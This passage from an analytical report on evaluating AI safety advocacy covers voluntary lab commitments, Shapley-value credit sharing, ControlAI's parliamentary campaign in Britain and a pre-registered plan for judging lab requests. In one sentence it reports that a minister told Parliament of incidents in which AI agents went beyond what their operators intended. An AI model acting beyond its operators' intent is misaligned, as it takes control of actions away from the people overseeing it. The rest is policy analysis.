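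Three observations by mid-2027 would suggest that the principles or the meetings had changed something. First, a lab might cite one of the principles in its own rules as the reason for a specific new requirement. Second, two participants might separately describe a joint project, with a date and a result, that began with an introduction at one of the meetings. Third, unusual wording from the principles might appear in a draft of the global agreement on AI proposed for the G20 group of major economies, which would be evidence of influence on governments, though not yet on labs. Britain takes over the G20 presidency in January 2027, and ABC News reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the group's leaders to adopt the agreement at their summit in Manchester.

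Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind made the most measurable statement of the day when he said that research on safety and security needed "an order of magnitude more resources and talent". If Google DeepMind published its safety budget, a tenfold increase would be specific, costly and easy to verify. But Hassabis was describing what the world needs and made no promise on behalf of his company.

| Commitment | Specific? | Costly? | Adds to existing plans? | Verifiable? |
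|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect unreleased model weights (2023) | Partly | Yes, if done well | Unknown, as there is no baseline | Barely; 11 of 16 companies published no adequate evidence |
| Hire an external auditor (accord) | The date is, the auditor's duties are not | Only if the auditor gets wide access | Little at Anthropic and OpenAI, perhaps more at xAI | The hiring is, the quality depends on what the auditor may publish |
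| Set minimum internal standards (accord) | No | Depends on the standards | Unknown; all six had frameworks | Only if the companies publish them |
| Make AI safe, honest and transparent by design (Dumfries House) | No | Not as written | Nothing visible | No |

### Are weak commitments harmful or useful?

Critics of voluntary commitments make three main charges, and the evidence for them varies. One is that commitments take the place of laws. Duball describes the accord as a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump still opposes. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the White House's terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and "police yourselves". Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center said that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between labs would reduce the risks.

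The worry is reasonable, but the accord can't have caused opposition that preceded it. Trump was already against new rules and Congress was already deadlocked, so without the accord there might have been neither a law nor a promise. The accord also hasn't ended the demand for legislation. LaCasse reports that Bill Gates asked Congress for immediate action on AI two months later, and expects new debates on AI safety in the next Congress. If members who might have supported a bill say in those debates that the accord makes it unnecessary, the critics will have a good case.

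Critics also say that commitments reward companies for doing nothing. King and Lenox's findings support this for the chemical industry. The evidence for AI is weaker. Apple could call itself a signer of the White House commitments even though there was public evidence for only 4 of the 30 indicators. But Apple may have done more than it published, and nobody has measured what it gained by signing.

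Hardly any evidence supports the third charge, that commitments keep advocates busy. Staff who spend months negotiating the wording of a principle can't spend those months on a bill or a campaign. Whether that is a loss depends on what they would have done instead, and organizations seldom publish the time records that would show it.

Defenders reply that even a weak promise gives people a standard to cite, and this claim has the best evidence behind it. Critics could accuse Google of breaking its word over Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Wang and colleagues could score 16 companies on their promises, only because the companies had made them. Lab staff can use a public goal in the same way, as Karnofsky says Anthropic's did with the RSP. How much a promise helps depends on its wording. PauseAI UK could complain about a missing safety report because Google had promised reports, but nobody could show that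 a model was insufficiently "honest by design".

The evidence that commitments build useful contacts is weaker. Four companies founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, the same month they promised the White House they would share information about risks. The Forum has since published technical reports meant partly to help companies keep such commitments. Its members averaged 74 percent on Wang and colleagues' scale, against 41 percent for the other companies. Regular contact may help companies keep their promises, but the members are also the largest developers, with the most staff to write safety documents, and would probably have scored well without a forum.

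Finally, a commitment may become law. In the accord, the companies agreed that it might eventually make sense to turn its measures into laws or regulations. As a precedent, California and the EU now expect companies to have the safety frameworks they promised in Seoul. A law can bind companies that never signed the original commitment, which would make the commitment far more valuable than its own record suggests. But the law could also repeat the commitment's faults. If Congress copied the accord as it stands, for example, the law would require an external auditor without defining one.

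An organization can reduce these dangers while the text is still a draft by asking for a date, a definition and a public account of what each company changed. It can also decline to praise companies for signing without them. Wang and colleagues propose a report after six months, which would mean each company that signed the accord publishes one by the end of March 2027, but none of the deadlines the companies have agreed to so far requires this.

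## How should credit and cost be counted?

When a lab changes its practice after a campaign, several organizations often claim credit. Even if an evaluator can show that each contributed, a funder still has to decide which to support next and whether the money would do more good elsewhere.

### Two groups and one change

In an invented example, groups A and B both ask a lab to test its models before staff use them. The lab's chance of making the change depends on who campaigns:

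| Who campaigns | Chance of the change |
|---|---|
| Neither group | 10% |
| A alone | 20% |
| B alone | 20% |
| Both groups | 90% |

Together the groups raise the chance by 80 percentage points. Without A, the chance would have been 20 percent instead of 90, so A's counterfactual impact is 70 points, and so is B's. The two impacts sum to 140 points, more than the 80 the groups added together, because each includes the whole benefit of their working together.

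The Shapley value, a formula from game theory, avoids this double counting. An evaluator imagines the groups arriving one at a time, notes how much each adds, and averages that amount over every possible order. Whichever of A and B arrives first adds 10 points, and the other adds 70. Each group's average is therefore (10 + 70) ÷ 2 = 40 points, and the two shares sum to 80.

The Shapley value also handles cases in which either party alone would have been enough. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, gives the example of Newton and Leibniz, who invented calculus at roughly the same time. Each has a counterfactual impact of zero because the other invented it too, but the Shapley value gives each half the credit.

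The right figure depends on the decision:

| Decision | Figure to use |
|---|---|
| Whether to keep funding A when B will campaign anyway | 70 points |
| Whether to keep funding A when B is about to close | 10 points |
| Whether one funder should pay for both groups or neither | 80 points |
| How to share credit afterward without counting it twice | 40 points each |

Sempere thinks donors should also choose projects by their Shapley value. Suppose A and B run a campaign worth 80 points, which would lose 70 points if either left. Each then has a counterfactual value of 70 and a Shapley value of 40. A and B have separate funders, and each funder could spend the same money on another project worth 50 points. If both funders compare 70 with 50, they stay with the campaign and together gain 80 points, although the two other projects would have given them 100. If they compare 40 with 50, they both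 switch and gain the 100 points. But if B's funder won't move, A's funder would give up 70 points to gain 50 by switching. Funders who can talk to each other should therefore look for the best combination of grants, and a funder acting alone should ask what its own grant changes.

Even when the goal is to share credit, the result depends on who counts as a party. If B is really two organizations that achieve nothing unless both take part, A's share falls from 40 points to 30, and each half of B gets 25. An organization could therefore increase its credit by splitting in two. If the lab also counts as a party, because nothing can happen without it, A and B get 25 points each and the lab gets 40 of the full 90 points.

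To calculate a Shapley value, an evaluator also has to estimate a probability for every combination of groups, which means four estimates for two groups and 32 for five. Evaluators struggle to say what a lab would have done if just one group had not campaigned, so a Shapley value for five groups would be mostly guesswork.

### Judging organizations instead of campaigns

Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt doubted that anyone could reliably evaluate a single advocacy project. In a 2011 article for the Stanford Social Innovation Review, they compared two American campaigns, one for health care reform and one for a cap on carbon emissions. Both had years of preparation, a lot of money and some business support. Congress passed health care reform in 2010, while the climate legislation never reached the Senate floor. Teles and Schmitt thought the difference might have been mainly luck. They also warned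 against copying successful campaigns, because opponents adapt and tactics lose their effect, as when flooding Congress with phone calls became nearly useless once everyone did it.

In "The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy", Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt concluded that evaluating advocacy is a craft, "an exercise in trained judgment", and compared a good evaluator to an intelligence analyst who learns from unreliable sources by knowing them well. They argued that funders should support many strategies, accept that most will fail, and judge the whole portfolio over the longest period they can. Funders should also evaluate organizations rather than particular campaigns, by asking whether an organization adapts when a tactic fails and whether others in its field listen to it. Some of the benefits of an organization's work may go to other groups, as when it trains young staff who then leave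 for more prominent ones.

On this view, a nonprofit that fails to persuade any lab in 2026 may still be a good investment if it has a workable plan ready when an incident makes labs receptive in 2027. In a later interview, Firetail's *A shield not a sword*, Teles similarly compared advocacy to spinning a revolver with 20,000 chambers. Success depends mostly on chance, he said, but a group that hasn't loaded a bullet can't take an opportunity when one comes. He added that a terrible strategy can succeed through luck, which is why people read too much into victories.

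Teles called the article "more of a shield than a sword", meaning that people could use it to resist funders' demands for meaningless numbers. He wants organizations to measure things that help them improve, but worries that such measurement turns into auditing once a donor looks at it.

Making allowances for luck and long time horizons can also protect a weak organization, which can use them to excuse every failure or lack of results. A grant officer's judgment may depend on how well the director talks. Teles and Schmitt admit that organizations' leaders rate their friends too generously and their competitors too harshly, and many funders, advocates and lab staff in AI safety know each other. Waiting for results is also harder to justify for a funder who expects dangerous AI within three years.

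Teles and Schmitt are right that a single campaign is a poor test of an organization, but a long record is a fair one if the organization has written down every attempt. As a rough illustration, suppose a good organization causes the change it wants in 10 percent of its campaigns, a useless one never does, and evaluators can tell when an organization caused a change. One failed campaign is almost no evidence of which kind it is. A good organization has a 35 percent chance of failing ten times in a row, so ten failures favor "useless" by about 3 to 1, and thirty favor it by about 24 to 1.

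### ControlAI's 125 signatures

ControlAI is a nonprofit that campaigns to prevent the development of superintelligence. Its staff brief British lawmakers individually and ask them to sign a statement calling for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems. In 2026, lgonza and a co-author compared this work with eight other British campaigns.

The evaluators were not independent of ControlAI. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, which some ControlAI staff founded and which lists 140,000 messages to lawmakers, sent jointly with ControlAI, among its achievements. ControlAI also supplied some of the data and commented on a draft. The evaluators disclosed these ties and published their figures, so readers can check the comparison.

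In the 16 months to May 5, 2026, ControlAI collected 125 signatures, 93 from the Westminster Parliament and 32 from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. About 48.5 percent of the lawmakers who had not already supported the cause signed after a meeting. The table covers the six comparison campaigns that recruited parliamentarians and omits the two that recruited local councillors and voters. The ranges in the last column come from the evaluators' staffing estimates.

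| Campaign | Parliamentarians | Period | Parliamentary staff | Recruits per year | Per staff member per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 | 16 months | 3 | 94 | 31 |
| Zero Hour (climate and nature) | 246 | 5.5 years | 1–2 | 45 | 22–45 |
| People's Pledge (EU referendum) | 87 | 12 months | 3–5 | 87 | 17–29 |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask (climate law) | 412 | 3.5 years | 10–20 | 118 | 6–12 |
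| Net Zero Scrutiny Group (against net zero policies) | 50 | 3 years | 0.5–2 | 17 | 8–33 |
| Conservative Environment Network | 130 at its peak | 15 years | 3–5 | 9 | 2–3 |
| Results UK (international development) | 375 | 40 years | 6–8 | 9 | 1–2 |

ControlAI recruited quickly, especially for a group that started without parliamentary contacts and raised an unfamiliar issue. Its lead in efficiency is less certain, because Zero Hour would be ahead if it had one parliamentary staff member instead of two. Averages over decades also favor new campaigns, which can sign up the most sympathetic politicians first. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) still put ControlAI's support at "more than 125" on July 30. At the earlier pace, support would have reached about 147 by then, though Ahmed may have used an old figure.

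The evaluators concluded that funding ControlAI is probably among the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. Their comparison can't support that conclusion because it counts staff instead of money, and politicians' signatures instead of how much a signature reduces risk. The evaluators acknowledge that signatures are not policy impact and that some signatories might have reached similar views anyway.

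A commenter on *The spectre haunting the AI safety community*, a LessWrong post defending ControlAI's approach, was sceptical of the campaign's signatures. Only 35 of the 112 signatories at the time sat in the 650-member House of Commons. The commenter searched for statements on AI by five of them, picked at random, and found that only one, Ben Lake, had spoken about superintelligence. A motion about the dangers of chatbots had attracted 33 members, which suggested that such signatures are not hard to get. Five people are a very small sample, but the method is good, and an evaluator could apply it to every signatory before and after their briefing.

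### From signatures to labs

Some signatories have since taken up the issue in Parliament. In March 2026, Alex Sobel, a Labour member, proposed an amendment, which he drafted with ControlAI's input, that would let a minister order data centers or AI systems to shut down in an emergency. In September he introduced a bill, drawn up by ControlAI, to ban superintelligence, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 lawmakers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill. In November Lake led the first Commons chamber debate on regulating advanced AI, according to Davies (2026) in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*.

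ControlAI's role in the text of the bill is clear, but bills of this kind rarely become law, and the government said this one was not the right approach. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported that it was exploring narrower measures on national security. Four more steps would connect the signatures to a lab:

| Step | Evidence an evaluator would need |
|---|---|
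| The campaign changes government policy | Drafts, or testimony from officials, showing what the campaign altered |
| The policy becomes a law or an international agreement | A text that places a duty on labs, with a way to enforce it |
| The duty reaches the labs that matter | Terms that cover models trained outside Britain |
| A lab changes its practice | Observations by outsiders from before and after the duty began |

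AI incidents were also pushing British politicians in the same direction. In Narayan's *Artificial intelligence update* (2026), published the day before Sobel introduced his bill, the AI minister told Parliament about incidents over the summer in which AI agents had gone beyond what their operators intended. Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords who leads ControlAI's campaign there, cited OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face when she called for urgent action. The campaign may have prepared lawmakers to respond to the incidents, or the incidents may have influenced them more than the campaign did.

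On November 30, Burnham said that humans must always retain control over AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). At least three organizations could claim some credit. ControlAI had campaigned on loss of control for two years. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee had published *Guardrails for growth* (2026) twelve days earlier, and its chair, Liam Byrne, wrote in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026) that the report had set out many of the principles Burnham "picked up". The government's AI Security Institute had sent Burnham a letter the day before he spoke, and he quoted it.

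A Shapley value for these three would require eight probabilities that nobody knows. Interviews with the officials who drafted Burnham's remarks would be more useful, but even a good answer would explain only the remarks, not any change in what labs do. The committee's proposals are more directly related to lab practice because they cover controls on internal deployment and evidence of safety before release, but the government would have to adopt them first.

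### Harms, silence and secrets

A campaign can win what it asked for and still leave the world worse off. Teles and Schmitt warn that early victories can mobilize opponents, and that a small reform can convince politicians that they have dealt with a problem. Suppose a campaign raises the chance of a modest transparency rule by 20 percentage points but lowers the chance of a law five times as valuable by 5 points. That loss is equivalent to a 25-point drop in the chance of the modest rule, so it outweighs the gain. An evaluator should therefore also look at what opponents and legislators did after the victory.

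Relying on one political party is risky too. lgonza and a co-author report that the Conservative Environment Network fell from more than 130 members of Parliament to 49 after the 2024 election. ControlAI has recruited from several parties, which gives it some protection.

Organizations that work closely with a lab may hold back criticism to keep their access. Evaluators can easily miss this because the criticism never appears. They can ask staff which statements they dropped or softened, and compare what the organization publishes about labs that give it access with what it publishes about others. METR disagreed publicly with Anthropic about a risk threshold while its staff worked in the company's offices. This is evidence that METR didn't stay silent on an important question to keep its access, though it can't show what METR might have said without the arrangement.

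Private influence is hard to credit because an organization may say that it stopped a dangerous release but be unable to reveal the details. Funders will undervalue quiet advisers if they ignore all such claims, but believing every claim will reward boasting. An organization could keep dated records of its private work and let an assessor bound by confidentiality check a random sample. If three of its ten confidential claims are false, checking three at random gives a 71 percent chance of finding at least one false claim.

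An organization that chooses requests because they are easy to win can give up much of its potential impact. Suppose a lab has an 80 percent chance of publishing a document anyway, and a campaign raises that to 95 percent. Another campaign raises the chance of a safeguard worth twenty times as much from 2 percent to 7 percent. If the document is worth 1 unit, the first campaign has an expected benefit of 0.15 units and the second has an expected benefit of 1 unit, even though the first will appear to succeed 95 percent of the time and the second only 7 percent.

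### A plan written in advance

An organization that registers its requests can add a plan for judging each request. The table shows an example plan for an invented nonprofit that wants a lab to test models before staff use them.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Request | By December 31, 2027, the lab gives its testing team every new frontier model two weeks before other staff can use it, and keeps the model back if the results are bad |
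| Baseline | In January 2027 the public record shows no such practice. Forecasters with no ties to the nonprofit give it a 20 percent chance of starting by the deadline without a campaign |
| Rivals | A new law, an incident, a competitor's example, a large customer, or another nonprofit with the same request |
| Expected evidence | If the request mattered, drafts that use its arguments and a budget approved after it arrived. If it didn't, an older plan or budget. The nonprofit estimates how likely each is under both explanations |
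| Date of judgment | June 30, 2028, whatever has happened by then |
| Outside assessor | A researcher with no ties to the nonprofit or the lab, whom the funder pays and who publishes the result either way |
| Failure | No outsider can confirm that the tests began by the deadline, or the lab had already planned them before the request |

The plan should also name the harms the assessor will look for, such as new lobbying against testing rules. If publishing the plan would spoil private talks with the lab, the nonprofit can give the assessor a sealed, dated copy and publish it on the date of judgment.

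Teles and Schmitt might object that holding an organization to a fixed plan penalizes it for adapting. To allow for this, the nonprofit can add dated amendments with reasons, while the assessor still reports on the original request. If the lab offers one week of testing instead of two, the nonprofit should record whether it accepts that as a success before it learns how well the shorter tests work. A funder can also promise not to end a grant over one registered failure, so the nonprofit has less reason to hide it.

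The assessor should report the change and the nonprofit's influence on it separately. If the lab starts the tests on time but won't show its records, the nonprofit got what it asked for, but its influence remains unproven. If the records show that managers approved the budget in November 2026, the nonprofit still got what it asked for, but it can't claim to have caused the tests.
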